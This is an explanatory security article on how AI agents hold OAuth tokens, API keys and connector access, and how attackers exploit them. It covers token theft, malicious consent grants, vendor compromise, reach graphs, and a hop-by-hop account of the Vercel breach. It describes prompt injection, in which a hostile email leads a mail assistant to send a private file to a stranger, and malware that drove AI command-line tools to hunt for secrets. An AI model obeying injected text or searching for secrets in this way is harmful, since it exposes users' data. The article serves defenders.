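# Stolen credentials, OAuth abuse and vendor access as attack paths through AI agents

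## How an AI agent gets access to other systems

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines AI agents as software components that contain language models and can plan and execute actions on their own, based on a user's input and the context. Most of those actions happen in systems that someone else runs, such as a mail service, a document store or a customer database. These systems respond only to parties they recognize, so an agent needs credentials, which are anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. An attacker who obtains an agent's credentials, or gains influence over the agent itself, can enter these systems as an authorized user, often without exploiting a flaw in any of them. The damage may depend more on what that access allows than on the attacker's skill.

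A user might ask an assistant that reads their mail, files and code repositories to find the contract a customer sent last week and check whether the code is on track for the deadline in it. The language model cannot open a mailbox by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The surrounding program shows the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one of them, and the program executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses in choosing its next step. The program also holds the credentials, so it supplies the authority for the actions the model chooses.

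When a request arrives, the mail service needs to establish who or what is making it (authentication) and whether that party may take the requested action (authorization). Surapani and colleagues keep the two apart because they fail differently. An agent can present a valid token and still lack the user's permission for the specific action it is attempting.

### The credentials an agent can hold

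| Credential | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | What a thief can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | The user, and any program the user has given it to | Until someone changes it | Log in as the user, unless a second factor stops the login |
| API key | A program, often in a configuration file or secret store | Until someone revokes it, or until a set expiry date | Call the service with every permission attached to the key |
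| Session cookie | The user's browser | Hours to weeks, depending on the service | Continue the user's session on that site without logging in |
| Access token | The application, which presents it on each request | Minutes to hours | Call the services it covers, within its scopes, until it expires |
| Refresh token | The application, which presents it only to the server that issues tokens | Days to indefinitely | Obtain new access tokens, sometimes only with the application's own secret as well |

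Passwords are a poor way to give an agent access to other systems. OAuth, the standard that most connections between applications now use, exists largely because people used to give their passwords to other companies' software. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and got far more access to the account than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

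API keys avoid some of this, since a service can issue a separate key to each program. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. When several agents share a key, the service can't tell from the key alone which of them made a request, and revoking it cuts off all of them.

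Access tokens are short-lived because a service may keep accepting a token after someone has revoked it. As Hardt explains, a token can be a reference that the service looks up, or it can contain the permission itself along with a signature. A service can check a signed token quickly without contacting another system, but it may then miss the revocation. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* refuses developers anything longer than the default one hour because, with an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end a thief's session until the eight hours were up. Some other services can cancel access tokens immediately.

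Refresh tokens are usually more valuable to an attacker than access tokens. Watson (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft standard, that OAuth does not specify when refresh tokens expire, so each provider decides. Microsoft's default is 90 days for most applications. Microsoft issues a new refresh token at each use but does not revoke the old one, so a stolen copy can keep working after the real application has switched to a newer token. A single refresh token can also be used to get access tokens for several services, if the application has permission to use them. Microsoft provides some protection by tying each refresh token to one user and one application. An application that runs on a server normally has to prove its identity when it refreshes, so a thief would also need its secret, though an intruder on that server may well find both. This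 protection mostly disappears for applications that users install on their own devices, because any secret the developer embeds is in software that everyone can download.

### One OAuth authorization, step by step

Hardt's standard defines four parties. In the running example, the resource owner is the user, the client is the assistant's application, the authorization server is Google's login and consent service, and the resource server is Gmail, which holds the data. The steps below follow the version Google documents for web server applications.

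1. The user chooses to connect Gmail in the assistant's settings. The application, which its developer has already registered with Google, sends the user's browser to the authorization server with its own identifier and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The authorization server asks the user to log in. The password and any second factor go to Google, and the application never sees them.
3. The authorization server displays a consent screen with the permissions the application has asked for. The user approves or refuses.
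4. If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the application with an authorization code.
5. The application sends this code directly to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token and a refresh token. The direct exchange keeps the tokens out of the browser.
6. The application presents the access token to Gmail. Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and returns the mail.
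7. When the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new one. The user takes no part in this.

The user connects the file store and the code repositories in a similar way, which gives the assistant three standing connections. The first four steps take perhaps a minute, but the last two can repeat for months.

### What consent records, and what it outlasts

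The approval in step 3 creates an OAuth grant, which is a recorded permission that lets an application use an account without its password. The grant links an account, an application and a set of scopes, and sometimes has an end date. A scope is a label that specifies which kinds of action a token allows, such as reading files or sending mail. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on how applications present tokens, notes that no central registry of scopes exists. Each provider defines its own scopes for programs to read, so the consent screen shows users the provider's paraphrase.

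Ibrahim and Li observe that scopes limit what an application may do on a user's behalf, but the user's access still depends on their permissions in the service holding the data. An agent's token with permission to read files therefore gives access to a handful of folders if an intern granted it and perhaps the whole company's if an administrator did, though the consent screen can look identical. An ordinary scope also doesn't record the purpose of the access. A user who wants summaries of customer mail grants permission to read all mail, and the grant stays the same if the agent later reads the mailbox for some other reason.

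Multi-factor login protects only step 2. The tokens in common use are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any party in possession of one can use in the same way as any other holder. In step 6, Gmail checks the token but does not require a password or a code from a phone, because the user already provided those to the authorization server. A thief who copies the token can therefore start at step 6 without the second factor. Some systems also require the sender to prove possession of a cryptographic key, which would stop a copied token from working elsewhere, but plain bearer tokens do not have this requirement.

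Whether changing a password after a suspected break-in ends existing grants depends on the provider. Microsoft publishes a table of which events revoke which tokens. For applications that can keep a credential secret, as an agent platform on a company's servers normally can, refresh tokens remain valid after the user changes the password or resets a forgotten one. They also remain valid after an administrator resets the password through the Azure portal, but not after a reset through either of two other Microsoft consoles. Explicitly revoking the user's refresh tokens does invalidate them.

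Google is stricter about mail. According to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes, except those built on Apps Script, Google's scripting platform. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists the events that end a token, including a year without use and the user withdrawing the authorization, but not a password change. If the user of the example assistant changed every password on the same afternoon, the mail connection could stop while the link to the code repositories still worked. Withdrawing the authorization itself is safer than relying on a password change.

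### MCP servers, connectors and other companies

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as a replacement for writing a separate integration for every data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. It may run at the company whose data it serves or on the user's machine. The July 2026 specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. A remote server that uses it accepts access tokens, as Gmail does in step 6. A server on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the computer it runs on, and these credentials may be ordinary API keys.

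A connector is a ready-made link between an agent platform and an outside service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 MCP servers in the connectors directory for its assistant Claude, with millions of people using them daily. Anthropic authorizes most connectors through OAuth, and as a rule its connectors inherit the permissions of the person who connects them, with two exceptions. A custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can reach, no matter who makes the request. An administrator can also authorize a connector once for a whole organization, after which employees are connected automatically at their first login. Connectors' capabilities also change over time. An older Anthropic help page describes most of the company's own connectors as read-only, but Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that the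 Gmail connector now sends mail and the Drive connector can share files and move them to the trash.

These arrangements often give one company access to another's systems. If an outside vendor runs the assistant, the vendor's servers hold the tokens for the mailbox of every customer who has connected one. Companies also give guest accounts to each other's staff. Microsoft notes that an organization hosting a guest cannot revoke the guest's refresh token; the guest's home organization has to do it. Some connections involve no individual user. Google's service accounts, for example, belong to an application rather than a person, and an application using one doesn't need a user's consent.

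### Routes to legitimate access

An attacker can enter a system as an authorized party by stealing a credential. Infostealers, a class of malware, copy saved passwords, cookies and tokens from a computer. Credentials also leak without malware. Developers publish them in code by mistake, often enough that GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository. Google advises against putting tokens in web addresses because the addresses end up in log files.

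The attacker can instead abuse a grant, most simply by registering an application and persuading a user to approve it. The user logs in at the genuine authorization server, passes the second factor and consents, and the server issues tokens to the attacker's application as in the steps above. The attack leaves no stolen password to look for.

An attacker can also compromise a vendor that already has access to its customers' systems, then use that access. The Salesloft Drift incident of 2025 and the Vercel incident of 2026 both involved access through an outside company's product. The attacker may never face the customer's own login defenses, because the connection comes from an application the customer approved.

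In a fourth case, the attacker steers the agent that holds the credential, without stealing anything. This is a version of an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program is led to use its authority on behalf of a requester who has less. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler was allowed to write there, so it did, and the company lost its billing information. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use.

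The mail assistant is in much the same position, because it acts with the user's authority but reads text from anyone who knows the user's address. In a prompt injection, the agent follows text in such material as if it were an instruction from its user. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, in which the agent uses the user's authority to carry out instructions from outside content. They give the inbox as an example of something that needs protection but is also a source of hostile instructions. A message might lead the assistant to fetch a private file and mail it to a stranger. The file store and the mail service would each receive a valid token from the right application, with scopes that covered the request. Replacing the token would not help much, because the new one would go to the same agent, which would still read the same inbox.

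## Finding the credentials and grants that agents hold

An organization can't limit its agents' access, or end that access after a theft, until it knows which credentials the agents hold. No single console lists them all. Some are in files on a developer's laptop, some in a browser, and some on the servers of a vendor whose product an employee briefly tried. Whoever makes the inventory has to search these places separately and record the results in the same format.

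### What an entry needs

Each entry needs six fields. The owner is the person or team who can decide whether the access is still needed. The holder is the program or company that can present the credential, and it is often outside the owner's control. The table shows two example entries, one for the mail assistant's connection and one for a database password that a developer gave to an MCP server.

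| Field | Mail assistant's Gmail connection | Database password for an MCP server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | The employee who approved it | The team that runs the database |
| Holder | The assistant's vendor, on its own servers | The developer's laptop, and every other place with a copy |
| Scope | Read and send all of the employee's mail | Everything the database account may do |
| Expiry | None for the refresh token | None |
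| Last use | Date from the mail provider's logs | Date from the database's login records, if it keeps any |
| Means of revocation | Withdraw the authorization in the Google account | Change the password, then update every program that uses it |

The entry should identify a secret without containing it, for example by its last four characters, because a list of working keys would be worth stealing.

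How to revoke credentials deserves attention before anything goes wrong. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools that scan for leaked secrets, retested credentials it had found working in public code in 2022. More than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian's explanation is that teams have copied these credentials into build systems, repositories and vendors' products, and don't revoke them for fear of breaking something.

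### Where to look

| Place | Who can see the credentials | How to search | What people often miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration files | The computer's user and any program that user runs | Run a secret scanner over the whole machine, starting with agent applications' settings | Copies in caches, build outputs and editor settings |
| Environment variables | The program that receives them and any program it starts | Check the startup files and deployment settings that supply them | Build servers |
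| Browser sessions | The user, the service, and any malware on the computer | Review active sessions at each service and watch infostealer dumps for company accounts | Second browser profiles and home computers |
| Code repositories | Everyone with read access | Scan the full history as well as the current version | Personal repositories of employees and contractors |
| Transcripts and debug dumps | The user, local programs, and anyone who receives an export or upload | Scan the agent's entire data folder | Dumps that the agent writes after an error |
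| Grants on user accounts | The user and the account's administrator | Read the provider's list of authorized applications | Very recent grants, and access through API keys |
| Platform databases | The platform's operator | Match the platform's connection settings against the providers' records | Connections left over from trials |

### Configuration files and environment variables

Many services that agents use don't support OAuth, so users have to supply API keys. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that most MCP servers receive these keys as command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file that the agent application manages. The firm saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database. Moving a key into an environment variable may therefore do little to protect it, since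 the key can still be in a readable file.

The best-known figures on how MCP servers authenticate come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model read each one's README file, the instructions that accompany the code. Based on these files, 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived tokens that users generate for their own accounts, and only 8.5% used OAuth. 79% of the API keys were passed through environment variables.

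These percentages are rougher than later citations make them look. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the sample as 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories were not real servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, and Skverer thinks it probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials at all. The sample leaned toward popular repositories, and a README describes what a server accepts, which may differ from what a company has installed. Even if all the unidentified servers used OAuth, its share would be about 35%, well below the 53% for static credentials. The study dates from October 2025, so OAuth's share may have grown since.

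In 2025 a malware campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages that JavaScript developers install, and collected secrets from the computers it reached. GitGuardian re-scanned the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting a key from one file probably leaves copies elsewhere. Build servers made up 59% of the machines, and an inventory of laptops alone would have missed them. GitGuardian considers its counts conservative because the malware did not reach agents' memory folders or editors' caches.

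Malware can also get an agent to do the searching. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, developers installed malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. Ganesan, summarizing earlier incident reports, puts the theft at 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. The malware used AI command-line tools already on those machines to look for secrets. Any program the developer ran could read the tokens and keys on the disk, so the malware did not have to break into a protected store. A language model can also recognize a password in a file that no one thought to include in a list of places to search, so keeping a key in an unusual folder offers little protection.

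### Code repositories and chat tools

Developers often commit configuration files to a repository with the rest of a project. GitGuardian scans new public commits on GitHub for secrets. It looks for known key formats and uses machine learning to find passwords and other strings without a fixed format. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, and 2,117 of those, or 8.8%, worked when GitGuardian detected them. The working ones included Google API keys, keys for web-search services and database connection strings. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides, because the quickstarts for popular MCP servers show the key inside the configuration file.

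The MCP count of 24,008 includes keys that had already stopped working. The count of 2,117 is a minimum, because GitGuardian can test a key only if it has built a check for the service that issued it. GitGuardian cannot test another 1.3 million secrets elsewhere in its data, and it rates 17,000 of those as critical. A security team that deals only with confirmed keys would not act on any of them.

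Coding agents now write many commits. Over 2025, GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of commits co-written by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December. GitGuardian points out that a person still decides whether to publish these commits, so the higher rate can't be attributed to the model alone.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because developers take less care when they think outsiders can't see the code. Scanning code misses the 28% of incidents that occurred only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. Only 4% of incidents involved both code and these tools.

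An organization's secrets can also leak from repositories it doesn't own. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent then called Moltbot. One was a token for the note-taking service Notion that exposed all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. Another set of credentials gave full control of a financial startup's computing cluster. Searching public GitHub for a company's name, internal hostnames and key formats might find workspaces that employees published from personal accounts, which a scan of the company's own GitHub organization would miss.

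Deleting a leaked key from the current version of a file leaves it in the repository's history, and other people may have copied it already. The leak remains a risk until the service that issued the key stops accepting it.

### Model keys and LLMjacking

Keys for AI services are a fast-growing part of these leaks. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked AI keys in 2025, 81% more than the year before. These keys may not give access to company data, but they are easy to sell. In LLMjacking, an attacker runs language models on someone else's key or cloud account, or resells the access, and the account's owner pays.

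The costs can build up before anyone sees a monthly bill. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents that Google's security teams observed. At some organizations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. These are extreme cases, and Google's figures don't include a typical loss. Okta, which sells identity software, lists three other victims in its study *Signing in without actually signing in*: an organization that lost nearly $1 million, a software architect with a $25,000 bill, and an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key.

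As well as model keys, the inventory needs to include any credential that can create a model key or use a model through a cloud account. In the incidents Google described, attackers most often got in with credentials broader than model keys, such as cloud account keys, GitHub personal access tokens and active sessions. In some cases they used a compromised employee account to create new keys, which got around multi-factor login. For model keys, the spending cap is also worth recording. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other providers let customers set one.

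### Transcripts and debug dumps

An agent's transcript contains the text the agent read and the results its tools returned. If the agent opened a configuration file while fixing a bug, the transcript also contains any key in that file. The agent's developer may keep more copies of the transcript for debugging or training. Attackers who breached Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found working customer credentials in stored records of agents' sessions.

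Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes a blog, describes a smaller example in the open-source agent Hermes. When a request to a service failed, Hermes saved the whole request for debugging, including the token. Users could export their Hermes profiles, and the exporter left out the files that people would expect to contain secrets, such as settings, logs and transcripts, but included the saved requests. Foma found seven of them in its own installation, each with a live token. One installation can't show how common the problem was, but other agents that save full requests could leak tokens in the same way.

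Redacting secrets when a file leaves the machine does not protect the copy that stays behind. According to Foma, Claude Code removes known key patterns before it uploads a transcript as feedback, but the session log on the user's disk remains in plain text. Since November 2026, Hermes has masked tokens before writing its dumps, but the old dumps are unchanged. Incident response can create another copy of the secret. Foma planted a fake token in a test installation and ran a forensic tool made for Hermes, and the resulting evidence file contained the full token.

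The search should therefore cover everything in the agent's data folder, including file types that its documentation doesn't mention. An ordinary secret scanner is a better choice for this than a coding agent, because the agent would probably copy any key it found into its own transcript and send it to the company that runs the model.

### Browser sessions

People who use an agent through a website leave a session cookie in their browser, and infostealers take these cookies in bulk. Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which criminals had released for free on Telegram on August 2, 2026. It searched the data for the token formats of AI services and found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 machines. Of those tokens, 164 had not expired by the release date. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI, and 24 working API keys for AI services.

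Okta's broader conclusion, that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, depends on how it counted. It counted 9,829 Google tokens from 4,144 machines as AI-related, although Google uses the same login for all its services. About 71% of the machines had a Google token, and about 7% had an Anthropic one. The Google tokens may well be the more serious loss for a defender, because they can open the mailbox directly. Okta judged whether session tokens were still valid by their expiry dates, but services may already have ended some of the unexpired sessions. The dump was a single free sample, so the percentages may not hold for stolen data in general.

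Thieves have used Claude sessions taken this way. Anthropic emailed affected users, and Notebookcheck reported that the company had made no public statement at that point. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, which quotes the email, lists Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed as the Windows malware and Atomic Stealer as the malware on a small number of Macs. It traces the infections to unofficial downloads and malicious apps unconnected to Claude. One recipient blamed a pirated game for the infection.

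Anthropic signed the affected users out, which made the stolen cookies useless. It also removed their saved payment methods, refunded unauthorized charges and told them to remove the malware before changing any passwords. The order matters because a user who logs in again on an infected computer gives the thief a new cookie.

The reported harm was stolen usage and charges. But a thief with access to a victim's Claude session could presumably also use the connectors the victim had authorized, for example by asking Claude to search the victim's mail. The connector's token would stay on Anthropic's servers, so the thief could not copy it and would lose access when the session ended. The recovery steps that Help Net Security lists do not cover connectors. A victim who had connected a mailbox or file store should check what Claude did there while the thief had access.

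### Grants on user accounts

Whether an employer can see and end such connections depends on two accounts. The first is the employee's account with the AI company. Anthropic's terms allow the company to link an account that uses a work email address to the employer's enterprise account, and the employer's administrator may then be able to monitor and control the employee's account. This would not apply to an employee who signed up with a personal address.

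The employer has a better view of the other account, the one that holds the data. If an employee connects a company Gmail account to a personal Claude account, the grant is still on the company's Google account. Google gives administrators a list of the outside applications that have accessed their users' Google data, and lets them block an application, mark it as trusted, or keep it away from restricted services. Administrators can therefore find and block Claude's access to company mail even if they can't see the Claude account. The list would not show them what the employee, or a thief, had asked Claude to do with the mail.

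The list can be late and incomplete. Details of an application typically appear 24 to 48 hours after a user authorizes it, which is enough time for an attacker's application to copy a mailbox. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns that some authorized applications never appear, apparently because of a fault in Google's console. An administrator can still block one of these by adding it as a new application, but must first learn about it from another source, such as the employee who authorized it.

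Each provider records only the grants on its own accounts, so the administrator has to repeat the search at every service that holds company data. Lists of OAuth grants also omit anything that connects with a static key. If Skverer's figures are roughly right, more than half of MCP servers connect this way. Their keys may appear in the issuing service's list of keys, or someone may find them only by scanning the machines.

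### Platform databases

A customer can't search the servers where an agent platform or MCP host keeps its credentials, but it can list the connections shown in the platform's settings and compare them with the grants and keys listed at each connected service. A key pasted into the platform will usually appear at the issuing service under whatever name its creator chose, so naming each key after the platform that receives it makes the comparison much easier. The customer has to ask the operator about copies in backups and logs.

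One flaw in such a platform can expose many customers. GitGuardian found one in Smithery, a popular registry that also hosts MCP servers. A bug in how Smithery built the servers exposed a token with far more permissions than it needed. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and read thousands of customers' API keys for hundreds of services. A customer with a record of the keys it had given Smithery could have replaced them as soon as it heard of the flaw, without waiting for the company to work out whose keys were at risk.

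## Tracing what a stolen credential can reach

The scope in an inventory entry covers only what a credential allows directly. If a token grants access only to a mailbox, but one of the messages contains a database password, a thief with the token can also get into the database. To find such connections, a defender has to link the inventory entries, usually by drawing a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges).

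### Drawing the graph

Each node in the graph is a credential, an account or a resource, such as a mailbox or a repository. An edge from one node to another means holding the first gives access to the second. A chain of edges is an authorization path, and a credential's reach is every node that a path from it leads to.

The lists of grants that providers publish supply only some of the edges.

| Edge | Why it exists | Where to find it |
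| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth token → mailbox | A user approved an application | The mail provider's list of authorized applications |
| Employee's account → internal tool | The tool accepts the company's single sign-on | The login system's list of connected applications |
| Mailbox → account at another service | The service sends password-reset links to that address | The service's user list, or sign-up messages in the mailbox |
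| Repository → API key | A developer committed the key | A secret scanner |
| Write access to a repository → build server's credentials | The build server runs the code in the repository | The build settings |
| Vendor's server → customers' tokens | The vendor needs the tokens to run its product | Grants that name the vendor |

One system may identify an employee by email address, while others use a username or a number. If the graph treats these as different people, a path that crosses between systems will seem to stop where it leaves the first one. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sola, where they work, builds its graph. Sola uses fixed rules to add edges within one vendor's systems and matches identifiers to add edges between vendors. A language model proposes further edges, which the system checks against real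 data before accepting.

Labeling each edge with the action it permits also helps. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to agents, uses a separate graph for each right. For instance, a party holds the right to read if a path in the reading graph leads to it from the root, where all authority starts. This suits delegation, because someone with permission to read can pass on only permission to read. But theft can turn one right into another. A thief with read-only access to a repository can find a key in it that allows them to delete a database, so a defender needs all the rights in one graph.

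### Computing reach

If s is the stolen credential, its reach R(s) is the set of all nodes v, other than s, for which a directed path runs from s to v. A breadth-first search computes it:

1. Mark the stolen credential as found and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first node out of the queue and look at every edge that leaves it.
3. Whenever an edge leads to an unmarked node, mark that node, note which node led to it, and add it to the end of the queue.
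4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. The marked nodes, apart from the start, are the reach.

The search handles each node and edge at most once, so it can't get stuck in a loop. The notes from step 3 give a shortest path to every node found, which helps explain, for example, why a calendar token puts the payroll database at risk.

The idea dates back to the 1970s. In the Take-Grant model, an early access graph, one party can take rights from another or grant its own. *Trust Brokerage Systems for the Internet* recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed that linear time is enough to find a path by which one party could gain access to an object, so doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work. *Algorithm for searching bridges of specified types in the protection graph* (2012) applies breadth-first search to the same model.

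Some newer tools list the attack paths themselves. *ATAG* (2025), which draws attack graphs for multi-agent applications, finds every sequence of steps from an entry point to an attacker's goal. This helps defenders choose which step to block. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so it is more practical for a large organization to calculate reach first.

Running the same search backward from a customer database lists everything whose theft would expose that database, often including things outside the organization. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) applies the clean source principle, which holds that a resource is only as secure as everything that has control over it. The security of a company's mail therefore depends on any vendor with a token for it, and on the laptops of that vendor's staff.

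### A worked example

Suppose a company's agent platform accepts a token that lets its holder use 1 mailbox, 1 file drive and 40 code repositories. One repository contains a key to 12 cloud storage buckets. Nothing else in the mailbox, drive or repositories gives further access.

The search first finds 42 resources, which are the mailbox, the drive and the repositories. It then finds the key in one of the repositories and uses the key to find the 12 buckets. The reach contains 54 resources and the key, for a total of 55 nodes.

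| Situation | Resources reached | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1 mailbox + 1 drive + 40 repositories + 12 buckets | 54 |
| Key removed from the repository | 1 mailbox + 1 drive + 40 repositories | 42 |
| Token limited to 2 repositories without the key | 1 mailbox + 1 drive + 2 repositories | 4 |
| Token limited to 2 repositories, one with the key | 1 mailbox + 1 drive + 2 repositories + 12 buckets | 16 |

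The last row shows the risk of narrowing a token's access without checking what the remaining repositories contain. The token no longer gives access to 38 of its 40 repositories, but the thief can still reach every bucket.

If a colleague once emailed the same key to the mailbox's owner, removing the key still leaves a second path through the mailbox, and the total stays at 54 until someone deletes the emailed copy too. A defender should therefore run the search again after each proposed change. If a thief has already copied the key, only revoking it cuts off access to the buckets.

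The totals measure access, which is a rough guide to harm. One bucket of medical records may matter more than all 40 repositories, so a real graph should also record what each resource contains.

### Secrets stored inside data

The token in the example might have a scope that lets it read repositories, but that scope covers only actions at the company that hosts them. The cloud provider accepts the key without the token. The link between the token and the key exists only in the text of a file, so neither company has a record of it, and a reviewer can't find it by comparing lists of scopes.

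Logs create the same kind of edge. In November 2026 an intruder broke into the servers of NEAR AI, which runs AI models for other companies, and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) also reports that logs exposed the API keys of two of its cloud customers. Until NEAR AI revoked the keys, anyone who could read those logs could also use the customers' accounts.

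A stolen credential can lead attackers through several systems. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that started with a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. The key was for an installation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models. The attackers used it to get GitHub tokens, then reached a release pipeline and used that to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The package stole credentials from the people who installed it, so tracing what the attackers could reach means starting another search from each of those people's machines.

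To find these edges, a defender can scan every reachable resource for secrets, look up what each secret opens, add the secret to the graph as a new node and run the search again. Some resources will be too large or too private to scan, and marking them as unknown is safer than assuming they contain no secrets.

### The Vercel incident, hop by hop

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its customers store settings there called environment variables, which often include API keys and database passwords. In April 2026 Vercel disclosed that an intruder had read some of these variables. The intruder got in through Context.ai, a startup whose AI Office Suite included agents that could act in a user's other applications.

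Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* dates the start of the breach to February 2026. Hudson Rock, which collects data stolen by infostealers, found that the Lumma infostealer had infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading Roblox cheats. The stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and logins for several developer services. Hudson Rock thinks it highly probable that the intruder got in this way, because its records show no other infection at Context.ai.

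The infection is well documented, but its link to the break-in is an inference from one company's database. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* describes the link as unconfirmed, and according to The Stack, Context.ai has not published how the intruder got in. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks the infection and the theft of tokens from that computer as confirmed, citing Hudson Rock, the news site CyberScoop and Context.ai. But CyberScoop repeated Hudson Rock's finding, and Context.ai's statement doesn't mention malware, so Hudson Rock is the only independent source among the three.

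Trend Micro also corrected its dates. It first said that the intrusion began in June 2024 and that the intruder had access for 22 months. On April 21 it revised the start to February 2026 and the length of access to about two months, counted from the infection to Vercel's disclosure.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that in March the company detected an intrusion into its Amazon cloud environment, stopped it, and shut the environment down. In April, with information from Vercel, the company learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users of the suite before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled any copied tokens, because Google issued them and decides whether to accept them.

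Context.ai and Vercel broadly agree about what came next, although CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that each partly blames the other. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says the intruder appears to have used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's package of mail, files and calendars for companies. Vercel says the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account.

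The bulletin from Vercel (2026) is the only first-hand account of the remaining steps. The Workspace account gave the intruder access to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to one of Vercel's environments. The intruder, whom Vercel rated as highly sophisticated, then moved through further systems, listing and decrypting customers' variables that were not marked "sensitive". Vercel hasn't explained how access to a Google account led to access to a Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the intruder may have used single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, or another tool connected through OAuth.

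Hudson Rock proposes a different route into Vercel's infrastructure. The employee whose computer was infected belonged to Context.ai's team on Vercel and had opened the team's page of environment variables. Hudson Rock believes this access helped the intruder, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai describes such a step. The employee's access was through a customer account, which should have led only to Context.ai's own projects.

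One customer's report suggests that at least one key leaked from Vercel before the company disclosed the break-in. He said OpenAI warned him on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement, about a leaked API key that he had stored only on Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single public report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the break-in by then.

| Edge | Who established it | What would have cut it |
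| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected computer → Context.ai's systems | Hudson Rock, by inference | Revoking the employee's stolen credentials in February |
| Context.ai's systems → users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai, as likely | Tighter limits on which accounts and servers could read the tokens |
| OAuth token → employee's Workspace account | Context.ai and Vercel | Revoking the token in March, or a Workspace setting that blocked the application |
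| Workspace account → Vercel account | Vercel, without the method | Unknown; perhaps a separate second factor |
| Vercel account → internal systems | Vercel, without naming the systems | Narrower permissions for the employee's account |
| Internal systems → customers' variables | Vercel | The "sensitive" setting on each variable |
| Variables → customers' other services | One customer's report | Revoking each key at the service that issued it |

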